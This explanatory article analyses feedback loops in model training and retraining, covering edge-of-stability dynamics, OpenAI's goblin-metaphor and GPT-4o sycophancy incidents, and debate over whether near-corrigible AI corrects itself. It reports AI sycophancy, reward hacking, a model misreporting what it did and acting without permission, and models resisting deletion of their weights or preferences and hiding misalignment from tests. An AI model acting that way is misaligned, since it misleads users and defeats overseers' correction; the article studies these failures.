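The approximation diverged at every learning rate because the loss always had some negative curvature, but real training stayed stable. Although the negative curvature was usually less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature, it still produced a multiplier above one, which eventually dominates a linear forecast. A developer relying on the linear test would have judged all of these runs unstable.

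After the researchers added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part, the approximation often located an edge. At one checkpoint, simulated training stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. The edge disappeared when the learning rate had fallen far enough, or when each step used too few examples.

Exceeding the limit by a large amount can still do harm. At the highest learning rates, the actual rate was about ten times the estimated limit, and although training didn't diverge, the final loss was worse.

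### Noise lowers the limit

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Different examples have different curvatures, so the multiplier changes from step to step. For batches of one example, Wu, Ma and E show that the average deviation is multiplied by 1 − ηa each step, where a is the average curvature, while the average squared deviation is multiplied by

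(1 − ηa)² + η²s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. Mean-square stability, as defined for the Gaussian loop, requires this sum not to exceed one. The noiseless condition is the same without the second term, which is never negative, so the mean-square condition is stricter whenever the examples differ.

Their toy problem has two examples and two minima. At the first minimum, both examples have a curvature of 2. At the second, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. With η = 0.7, plain gradient descent has a multiplier of −0.4 at both minima and can settle at either. SGD at the second minimum has a multiplier of 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws, and its average squared distance from the minimum grows by 75 per cent a step. In simulations, SGD started near this minimum always moved to the other one.

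They then tried the same thing on networks. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 had found a solution with s = 51.7 for 1,200 clothing images, some randomly labeled. For batches of B examples out of a much larger dataset, the theory allows s to be at most about √B/η, which is 20 for batches of four and 100 for batches of a hundred. SGD left the solution with batches of four but stayed with batches of a hundred. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) later proved for such solutions that a smaller batch cannot raise the stability limit.

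Noise also changes the balance at the edge. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add random kicks with variance η²σ² to the equations from Damian and colleagues. To keep the curvature constant, the average of x² still has to be 2α/β. But the kicks now add to x² every step, so the multiplier has to remove the same amount, which requires y to be negative:

y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α).

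The curvature therefore settles below 2/η, and further below when batches are smaller and noisier. The formula agreed with measurements on small image classifiers.

The mean-square condition can be too strict for a single run. Suppose η = 0.1, 99 per cent of examples have a curvature of 1, and the rest have a curvature of 120. The average curvature is 2.19, below the limit of 20. Most steps multiply the deviation by 0.9, but one in a hundred multiplies it by −11, so the average squared deviation roughly doubles every step. A typical run still converges, because about 23 ordinary steps offset the growth from one large step, and there are on average 99 ordinary steps for every large one.

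More recent work therefore uses the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of the deviation. In this example it is about −0.08 per step. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that SGD is stable in probability at a point exactly when the exponent is negative. The survey *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a similar theorem for minima of the full nonlinear loss, which determines stability unless the exponent is exactly zero. According to the survey, the exponent is hard to use for anything beyond local stability.

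### Kinks and thresholds

The theorems behind the linear test require slopes that vary continuously, and ordinary training breaks that requirement. ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks, outputs 0 for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. This function's kink at 0 can create kinks in the loss, where the slope, and therefore the training step, changes abruptly.

The simplest loss with a kink is L = |x|. Gradient descent subtracts η when x is positive and adds η when x is negative. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.05, x alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, and a smaller step only makes the swings smaller. The curvature is zero on both sides of the minimum, which is below 2/η for any step size, so the 2/η limit does not predict this oscillation.

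Even a map that is continuous can mislead if it has a kink at the fixed point. Simpson (2016), in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, notes that such a point can be unstable although every multiplier on both sides is below one in absolute value. A loop in which each value depends on the previous two shows how:

- if the current value is positive, next = −1.8 × current − 0.9 × previous,
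- otherwise, next = −0.5 × current − 0.9 × previous.

Each rule alone has multipliers with absolute value 0.95, so the loop would return to 0 under either one. But if the loop starts with 0 and then 1, its next values are −1.8, 0, 1.62, −2.92, 0 and 2.62. They grow in size by 62 per cent every three steps because the loop keeps switching rules, much as alternating two stable retraining recipes produced growth in the first section.

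Pass/fail filters cause larger jumps. Suppose a developer adds a batch of the model's own answers to the training data only if the batch's average score is above a pass mark. Let x be the model's deviation from the intended behaviour, and suppose that behaviour sits exactly at the mark:

- if x ≤ 0, the batch fails and x' = 0.5x,
- if x > 0, the batch passes and x' = 0.5x + 1.

The loop goes from −0.1 to −0.05 and then −0.025, and converges to 0. Starting from 0.001, it goes to 1.0005 and then 1.5, and settles at 2. The slope is 0.5 on both sides of 0. Someone who tested the loop only with negative deviations would find it stable. Moving the pass mark up to 0.01 makes 0 linearly stable to small deviations of either sign, but a deviation of 0.011 still ends at 2.

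Filtering answers one at a time can remove the jump. If individual scores vary around x with a standard deviation of 1, the share that passes changes gradually with x. If the push is also proportional to that share, the slope of the map never exceeds 0.9, so the linear test works and the loop converges from every starting point. But half the answers now pass at x = 0, so the intended behaviour is no longer a fixed point, and the loop settles at about x = 1.95. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope can reach 4.5 near the mark, and the loop behaves almost as if it had a jump.

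A kink can also make stability disappear without warning. In the loop

x' = m + 0.5x for x ≤ 0, and x' = m − 1.5x for x > 0,

the fixed point has multiplier 0.5 while m is negative and −1.5 as soon as m is positive. A developer who tracked the multiplier while m slowly rose would never see it approach −1. With m = 0.01, the loop alternates between about 0.0086 and −0.0029. *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025) covers this kind of transition, called a border collision, and gives conditions under which it leads to a longer cycle or to chaos.

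Always choosing the top-scoring output acts as a threshold. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability u and answer B otherwise, and the next model trains only on the more probable answer. The next model's probability of giving A, u', is then 1 if u is above one half and 0 if it is below. Both end states have multiplier 0, the most stable value possible, but models starting at u = 0.499 and u = 0.501 end up with opposite behaviour after one round.

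Sampling at a temperature T, which controls how random the choice is, replaces the jump with a slope. An even split is then a fixed point, as in the self-rewarding loop. Its multiplier here is 1/T, so the fixed point is neutral at T = 1 and unstable at any lower temperature. The multiplier grows without limit as T approaches zero.

### From training steps to rounds of retraining

The edge of stability is good evidence that an unstable multiplier does not always lead to runaway drift. It is weaker evidence that a retraining loop would stabilise itself in the same way, because self-stabilisation depends on features of gradient descent that retraining may lack.

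Each gradient descent step moves against the slope of a single loss, which is why the third-order term pushes the curvature down instead of up. A round of retraining also changes the data or the reward, so it generally doesn't follow the slope of any fixed loss, and its higher-order terms can have either effect.

The sign of the multiplier also matters. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so successive errors have opposite signs and largely cancel in the average. A retraining loop that reinforces its own errors has a multiplier above 1, so its errors keep the same sign. In the selection loop with plain and flattering answers, flattery stopped growing only when it had completely replaced the intended behaviour. A traffic forecast that overshoots is a closer match to gradient descent, because its errors also alternate in sign.

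Step size and batch size influence which solution training reaches within a round, so changing either one changes the retraining map, even with identical data and rewards. Chaotic swings make paired runs harder to compare, because a tiny difference between two models might grow during training for reasons unrelated to feedback between rounds. The success of central flows suggests comparing averages over many late training steps instead of single checkpoints.

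Kalra and colleagues made one measurement that connects steps and rounds. They computed training steps for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on mixtures of mathematics and the original web text, which acts as anchor data. For each mixture, they measured how large a step the model could take before its loss rose on the original text and on several tests. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, only very small steps avoided raising the loss on the original text. The model could take the largest step without raising any of the losses when about 70 per cent of the mixture was original text.

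They then trained the model on a billion words and word fragments of each mixture. Scores on a test of general knowledge held up best when the steps stayed within the measured limit, while scores on mathematics problems usually improved most when the steps exceeded it. The best compromise was a mixture with about 60 per cent original text, close to the prediction. The method predicts how much one round of training will disturb existing behaviour, but researchers would have to repeat the round to find out whether later rounds undo that disturbance or add to it.

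## Two OpenAI incidents: goblin metaphors and a sycophantic GPT-4o

Developers of commercial chatbots retrain them often but rarely publish how a particular behaviour changes across versions. OpenAI has done so for two failures. In the first, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more over several releases. In the second, an update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 made ChatGPT so sycophantic (quick to flatter and agree) that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

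### How the goblins spread

OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the habit back to at least GPT-5.1. Users complained in November 2025 that this model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

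The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which came with an instruction to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. This comparison is useful because other explanations also fitted the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the guesses people made online, including that a couple of human raters loved goblins and that heavy training on code had taught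 the model how programmers talk about "cursed" behaviour.

The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some rewarded outputs mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often, some of its outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and training on them makes the mentions even more frequent. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

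OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, but retiring a personality that produced two thirds of them would have that effect even if the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding agent.

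### Why a rise of 175 per cent is not a multiplier

In a linear account of this loop, x is the rate of goblin mentions and the reward is the recurring error. The intended fixed point is the ordinary rate, which isn't zero because people sometimes ask about goblins. The multiplier is the fraction of one model's excess that reappears in the next.

A rise of 175 per cent multiplies the rate by 2.75, but 2.75 isn't the multiplier used in linear stability analysis. OpenAI changed its training between releases, so the two rates come from different retraining maps. Also, 2.75 is a ratio of total rates, whereas the multiplier applies to deviations from a fixed point. If 90 out of every 100 mentions before GPT-5.1 were legitimate, and that number stayed the same, the excess rose from 10 to 185, a factor of 18.5.

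The reward's continuing influence causes a further problem, which a made-up model can illustrate. Set the ordinary rate to 1. Suppose the reward multiplies the rate by k in every training run, and a share w of the next model's fine-tuning examples comes from the current model. The other examples mention goblins at the ordinary rate. Then

x' = k(1 − w + wx).

The multiplier is kw, and k(1 − w) is a constant push. If x starts at 1, the first release trained with the reward has a rate of k, whatever w is. A first rise to 2.75 therefore shows that k is 2.75 but leaves w unknown, so the multiplier could be anything from 0 to 2.75.

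| Share w from the current model | Multiplier | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 10 | Release 4, if the reward stops after release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.375 | 2.75 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 109 | 4.7 |

In the first row, a steady push raises the rate once and nothing carries over. In the second, some of the excess carries over, but the rate converges to a fixed point at about 4.9. Only the third row shows self-amplification, where each excess produces a larger one. Its formula has a fixed point at about −3.7, but a rate can't be negative, so the model can't be near it.

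OpenAI's series rises at GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which fits the second and third rows. It would also fit the first row if the reward's influence grew between releases.

### Separating self-amplification from a steady push

GPT-5.5 used more goblin metaphors even without the Nerdy personality. This looks like the best evidence for self-amplification, but the reward may still have been in use when the model's training began. The goblin metaphors in the fine-tuning data suggest that some of the habit passed from one model to the next, which would put the multiplier above zero, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it was above one.

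Four training runs could settle this. The developer would train the next model with and without the reward, and with and without the extra goblins in the reused outputs. In the made-up model with w = 0.5 and a current rate of 2.75, the results would be:

| | Extra goblins left in | Extra goblins filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| With the reward | 5.16 | 2.75 |
| Without the reward | 1.875 | 1 |

The current model's excess is 1.75. With the reward, leaving that excess in the data adds 2.41 to the next model's rate, so the multiplier is 2.41/1.75, or about 1.375. Without the reward, it adds 0.875, so the multiplier is 0.5. The constant push cancels in both subtractions, as in the paired runs proposed for RLHF. In this example, the habit amplifies itself only while the reward is present, so either removing the reward or filtering the data would stop the growth. OpenAI did both, which makes sense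 if the goal was to eliminate the goblin metaphors, but a later decline wouldn't show which fix was necessary.

The counts would also have to come from the same prompts each time. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) argues that raw frequency isn't enough to identify a tic, and that repeated observations in comparable contexts are needed. A count across all ChatGPT responses also changes when users pick another personality or ask about different things.

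Counting one word can miss training pressure that continues in another form. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that a training procedure for a clinical chatbot created as it ran. At step 117 it added one for over-elaborate paraphrase of what the person had just said, at step 152 one for asides between dashes, at step 162 one for long explanations of why a technique works, and at step 167 one for unprompted reassurance that an exercise wouldn't be a burden. If a reward still favours a whimsical style, filtering out goblins may just lead the model to mention other creatures, such as pigeons.

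### A coupling that depends on history

Because the goblin metaphors spread from Nerdy responses to ordinary ones, a linear stability analysis needs at least two variables, the rate of the metaphors under the Nerdy prompt and the rate under ordinary prompts. One entry of the Jacobian then measures how much a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt raises the rate under ordinary prompts.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured this kind of transfer on small open models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers that always contained the word "goblin", under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Afterwards it mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4 per cent under other prompts. They then added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. This cut the rate under other prompts to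 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt was 61 per cent. The penalty works like anchor data, since the original model stays fixed.

The transfer also depended on earlier training. After goblin training under one of three other prompts, the rate of goblin mentions was on average 63.5 percentage points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere. If the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. Earlier goblin training also made sycophancy spread more widely, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4.

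If this carries over to OpenAI's models, the Jacobian changed as the habit became part of ChatGPT's default behaviour, and an estimate from GPT-5.1 would have understated how far later training would spread the habit. It may not carry over, because Zhao and colleagues put the word in every training example, which teaches the habit far more directly than a reward that tends to favour it.

### The GPT-4o update

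The sycophancy incident lasted less than a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the new model's behaviour. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

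Willison (2025) records the change from a prompt that told the model to "match the user's vibe" to one that told it to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of its two postmortems, attributes the sycophancy to training that focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the second, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

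Changes that look harmless separately can combine badly. The formula for a policy trained under a KL penalty implies that the model will flatter about 2 per cent of the time if the penalty weight is 0.05, the reference policy flatters half the time, and the combined reward scores flattery 0.2 below a plain answer. If three changes each raise the relative score of flattery by 0.1, one change increases the share to 12 per cent, two to 50 per cent, and all three to 88 per cent. A developer who tested each change separately would see an increase of ten percentage points each time, and might well miss it without a test for flattery.

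OpenAI's checks before deployment included no such test. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

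### Whether the linear test covers a jump

The linear test applies to small deviations under an unchanged procedure. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the procedure, and the behaviour jumped in one round. In the calculation above, every round starts from the same reference policy, and the rewards don't depend on the previous model. The multiplier is therefore zero, and the loop reaches its new fixed point of 88 per cent in one update.

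A linear estimate of how far the fixed point moves also fails for a change this large. At the example's starting point, flattery rises by about 0.35 percentage points for each 0.01 of extra reward. Extrapolating that rate to an extra reward of 0.3 predicts 12 per cent flattery, but the correct figure is 88 per cent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this first-order estimate. Under weak optimisation, the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief is approximately

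s × covariance(agreement, reward),

where s is the strength of optimisation (one divided by the weight of the KL penalty) and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. The exact formula replaces the reward with e^(s × reward), up to rescaling, which gives rare answers with very high rewards much more weight.

The two formulas can predict opposite directions of change. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, each with a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99 per cent of those have a reward of 0 while 1 per cent have a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have a lower average reward, so the first-order formula predicts that their share will fall. At s = 0.5 it falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but at s = 2 it rises to 97 per cent, because the few agreeing answers with a reward of 5 outweigh the rest.

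Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A developer could run this check before an update, and it would be more informative than a multiplier about a jump that happens in one round.

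Rewards are not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were ordinary training recipes for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of one unusual update. They do suggest that sycophancy could also spread more slowly, through fine-tuning data. OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples come from people or existing models, so flattery could pass between generations in the same way as the goblin metaphors.

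We can't tell from the incident whether that would have happened. OpenAI restored the earlier version before releasing a successor to the faulty one, so there was no second round in which the flattery could fade or grow.

### Later cases

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission. As with GPT-4o, this was a regression in a single model, but OpenAI caught it before release. Either a changed reward or inherited training data could cause such a regression, and the behaviour alone doesn't distinguish between them.

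Swearing is a closer parallel to the goblins. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* collected anecdotes in August 2026. That November, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* covered a report by the evaluation company Vals. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, found that models swear mostly to themselves, when they are stuck. Some of the increase could therefore come from giving models harder tasks rather than from drift between generations.

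The broadest evidence comes from a Stanford study that Gubailovsky (2026) describes in the Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The researchers took 50 widely cited language model quirks from papers published between 2022 and 2025 and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average. Three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

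Developers read these papers too, and may have trained against the quirks that were easiest to fix. Sycophancy is harder to train away if users keep rewarding it, and steady pressure from their ratings could produce the observed rise without any self-amplification. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show that multipliers are below one in the first and above one in the second.

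## The claim that a nearly corrigible AI corrects itself

ChatGPT's goblins could pass to later models only through training data and rewards. A more capable AI could also help build its successor, for example by choosing training examples or looking for faults. Its errors might then shrink from one version to the next, if it wanted its overseers to find and fix them. An AI is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction from its overseers and help them carry it out.

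In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible AI tends to become more corrigible over time, so that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would then only need to make an AI close enough to corrigible, instead of specifying human values exactly.

### Christiano's argument

Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent misunderstands what its overseers want, it passes the misunderstanding on, and copying mistakes can add to it. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences. It may be wrong about those preferences, but a rough idea of them is enough to know that the overseers would want the errors reduced. Christiano compares the usual picture of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and a line of corrigible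 systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

The argument applies to what Christiano calls act-based agents, which act on their overseers' short-term preferences. One of those preferences is to be able to correct the agent, so it shuts down when someone presses the off button simply because that person wants it to. Christiano doesn't extend the claim to an agent that shares its overseers' long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight difference in values would give that agent a reason to resist correction.

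An act-based agent has to predict what its overseers would object to, but Christiano thinks this is easy in the important cases. People would object to an AI lying to them or disabling its off switch, and a smarter agent should be better at predicting those objections.

Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, so developers have to build agents in which such changes are unlikely. He also accepts that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, and he calls his argument "not at all formal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept, argued against relying on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to formalise and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might reinterpret the principle once it was smarter. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons rather than be a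 separate principle that the AI could reconsider.

### The argument as a map

In the language of maps, the state is the AI, and one round is the building of its successor. Let x be the AI's error about what its overseers want. An agent that copies its own preferences gives x' = x, the same neutral map as a generator retrained only on its own samples, and copying mistakes turn it into a random walk. If the overseers and a corrigible AI together remove a share k of the error each round, then

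x' = (1 − k)x.

Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect k to be positive.

Linear stability requires errors to shrink in every direction they can take, and a neural network has billions of directions. One mechanism can shrink errors in many directions at once, as real data did for the image generators, so the number of directions alone doesn't refute the argument. Christiano's answer to the remaining dangerous directions is to make errors along them improbable, but those errors would also have to be extremely small. If the component of an error along one of these directions doubles each round, it grows from one billionth to about 1 in 30 rounds.

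A broad basin is a stronger claim than linear stability. Suppose an AI supports a share w of its overseers' corrections, and that w changes each round by

w(1 − w)(0.1w − r(1 − w)).

Here 0.1w represents the AI's help in making its successor more corrigible, and r(1 − w) represents its efforts to protect itself from correction. At full corrigibility (w = 1), the multiplier is 0.9 for any r, but the loop returns there only if w starts above r/(0.1 + r). This threshold is 9 per cent when r = 0.01, which fits Christiano's picture, and 90 per cent when r = 0.9, which does not.

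### Errors that tests don't reveal

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that the correction process will "run out of fuel". Gillen is responding partly to Christiano and partly to Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms's AI would aim to empower its overseers without manipulating them, and an almost corrigible version would let its creators modify it until it was truly corrigible.

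Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests don't produce those stresses, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs. An AI faces the equivalent of that storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

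One of Gillen's examples is an agent that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. During testing it defers constantly. As it comes to know more than its overseers, it stops deferring, although its rule hasn't changed.

Gillen also doubts that engineers would fix the faults they do see. Training against examples of bad behaviour may remove the cause or merely teach the AI to pass the test. Let v be the error that tests reveal and h the error that they don't, and suppose that

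v' = 0.5v,
h' = h + 0.1v.

The multipliers are 0.5 and 1. If v starts at 1 and h at 0, then after ten rounds v is 0.001 and h is 0.2, where it stays. The test results look like rapid convergence.

Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards in coding environments and became misaligned more generally. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat evaluations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. This supports Gillen's doubt about patches, although researchers found the remaining misalignment by testing the model on different tasks.

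Gillen worries most about flaws that an agent would keep after examining itself. One could be an error in what the agent counts as correction. If it takes "correction" to mean whatever leaves its overseers satisfied, then asking it to become more corrigible makes it better at satisfying them, and its successor inherits the same misunderstanding. This error lies along a neutral direction, so the AI's willingness to help does not shrink it.

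In the comments on Gillen's post, one reader asked why an AI couldn't notice such a problem as it arose and alert its overseers. Gillen agreed this was possible when the change is gradual, as it might be with the imagined overseer, but expected many changes of mind to happen too fast for that. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the analogy and added that a slow build-up can go unacknowledged until a sudden crisis.

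One commenter replied that an AI that knows it is uncertain about people's wishes has a reason to listen to corrections, because it will treat each one as evidence. Gillen answered that this reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If an agent estimates a preference by averaging and its first 1,000 observations were misleading, one accurate correction removes only about 0.1 per cent of the error, and halving the error takes 1,000 corrections. The commenter responded that a good reasoner faced with very surprising corrections would look for a new hypothesis, such as that people's values had changed. That seems right if the reasoner has a sound model of how people express their values. If the model is slightly wrong, as Christiano thinks it inevitably will be, the agent can become confident in the wrong values and dismiss accurate corrections as mistakes.

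Gillen concludes that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail", and reports some success in persuading Harms of these concerns. Gillen based this estimate on imagining designs for an AI and listing flaws that would survive testing, and admits that this exercise could be biased in either direction. The exercise is good evidence that neutral directions exist, but much weaker evidence of how likely an AI is to have a catastrophic error along them.

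### Stability around a near miss

A nearly corrigible AI can also be a stable fixed point of retraining. Suppose an AI accepts every correction except changes to one part of itself, and restores that part whenever it helps build a successor. Errors elsewhere shrink with repeated retraining, but so does any change the overseers make to the protected part. The spectral radius is below one, but retraining returns the AI to its nearly corrigible state.

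Hao and Ho (2026) found selective resistance of this kind in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences, with a separate version for each. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to delete or replace one of these things. When the proposal targeted what the model identified with, refusals rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. When it targeted one of the other things, refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

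A model like this could pass most tests of corrigibility, because training has concentrated its resistance on one kind of change. When Hao and Ho gave the models control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves, and this tendency would make a near miss stable. But the models were choosing between options in short written scenarios, so the experiments don't show whether a real successor would inherit the tendency and pass it on.

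### When the overseers are wrong

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) questions whether an AI would understand its overseers well enough to be in the basin. Christiano's plan was to train an AI on tasks broken into small pieces, partly to protect the human overseer from harmful inputs. Dai argues that people lose much of what they know about being helpful when they see only small pieces, so the AI would be too literal and misjudge what its user wants.

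Dai asks about an AI that, when told to make money, secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know its user would disapprove. Christiano replies that this is a failure of competence, and not severe enough to push the AI out of the basin. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it. In the map, k stays positive after an honest mistake but falls if the AI conceals what it did.

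The same reply lists three goals: to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, to determine "whether and in what sense" this creates a basin of attraction, and to make the AI competent enough to be in that basin. So a year after the original essay, Christiano was treating the basin's existence as an open question.

Dai's later objection applies even if the AI understands its overseers perfectly. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022) points out that people can be wrong about their own values. They may overrate a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or choose advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI converges to what its overseers want, so a good outcome also requires the overseers to correct themselves. Dai adds that if human values have a broad basin, other approaches to alignment could rely on it too, so corrigibility would lose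 part of its advantage.

The AI can also influence its overseers. Let x be the AI's error and y the overseers', both measured from the values the overseers would hold after careful reflection. Suppose that each round moves the AI half of the way towards the overseers and the overseers a tenth of the way towards the AI:

x' = x + 0.5(y − x),
y' = y + 0.1(x − y).

The gap between the AI and its overseers has multiplier 0.4 and soon vanishes. But if both have the same error, neither moves, so a shared error has multiplier 1. If the AI starts with an error of 1 and the overseers with none, both end at about 0.17. If a fault in training also adds 0.01 to the AI's error every round, the gap levels off at about 0.017, but both errors keep growing by about 0.0017 a round, without limit. Comparing the AI with its current overseers would reveal only the small, steady gap.

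One commenter on Dai's post suggested that the basin is thin in some directions and thick in others, and that people could stay inside it with enough care. The commenter thought good habits of reasoning remove mistakes faster than they introduce them, which would mean that y has its own multiplier below one. Another commenter argued that corrigibility at least avoids locking in today's mistaken preferences. Dai wasn't persuaded, because overseers who don't want to reconsider their beliefs can use a perfectly obedient AI to lock those beliefs in.

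### Experiments with successive models

A few recent experiments follow a disposition through several generations of models, although the models don't deliberately help design their successors. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. They then had each copy continue number sequences, filtered out every output that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy generated numbers to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

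The owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Between the first and tenth generations, the rate was multiplied by about 0.90 per generation on average, which would halve it every six or seven generations. The drop to the first generation was much steeper, so a single multiplier doesn't describe the whole decline. The researchers picked two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter, so other lineages might lose the trait faster.

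Vo and colleagues also used the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt, to measure how far each model had moved from the original in the direction of the owl-trained ones. With the usual system prompt removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but this internal measure remained positive on every question. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift in activations to the original model, the original began to mention owls. A behavioural score of zero therefore doesn't establish that a disposition has gone.

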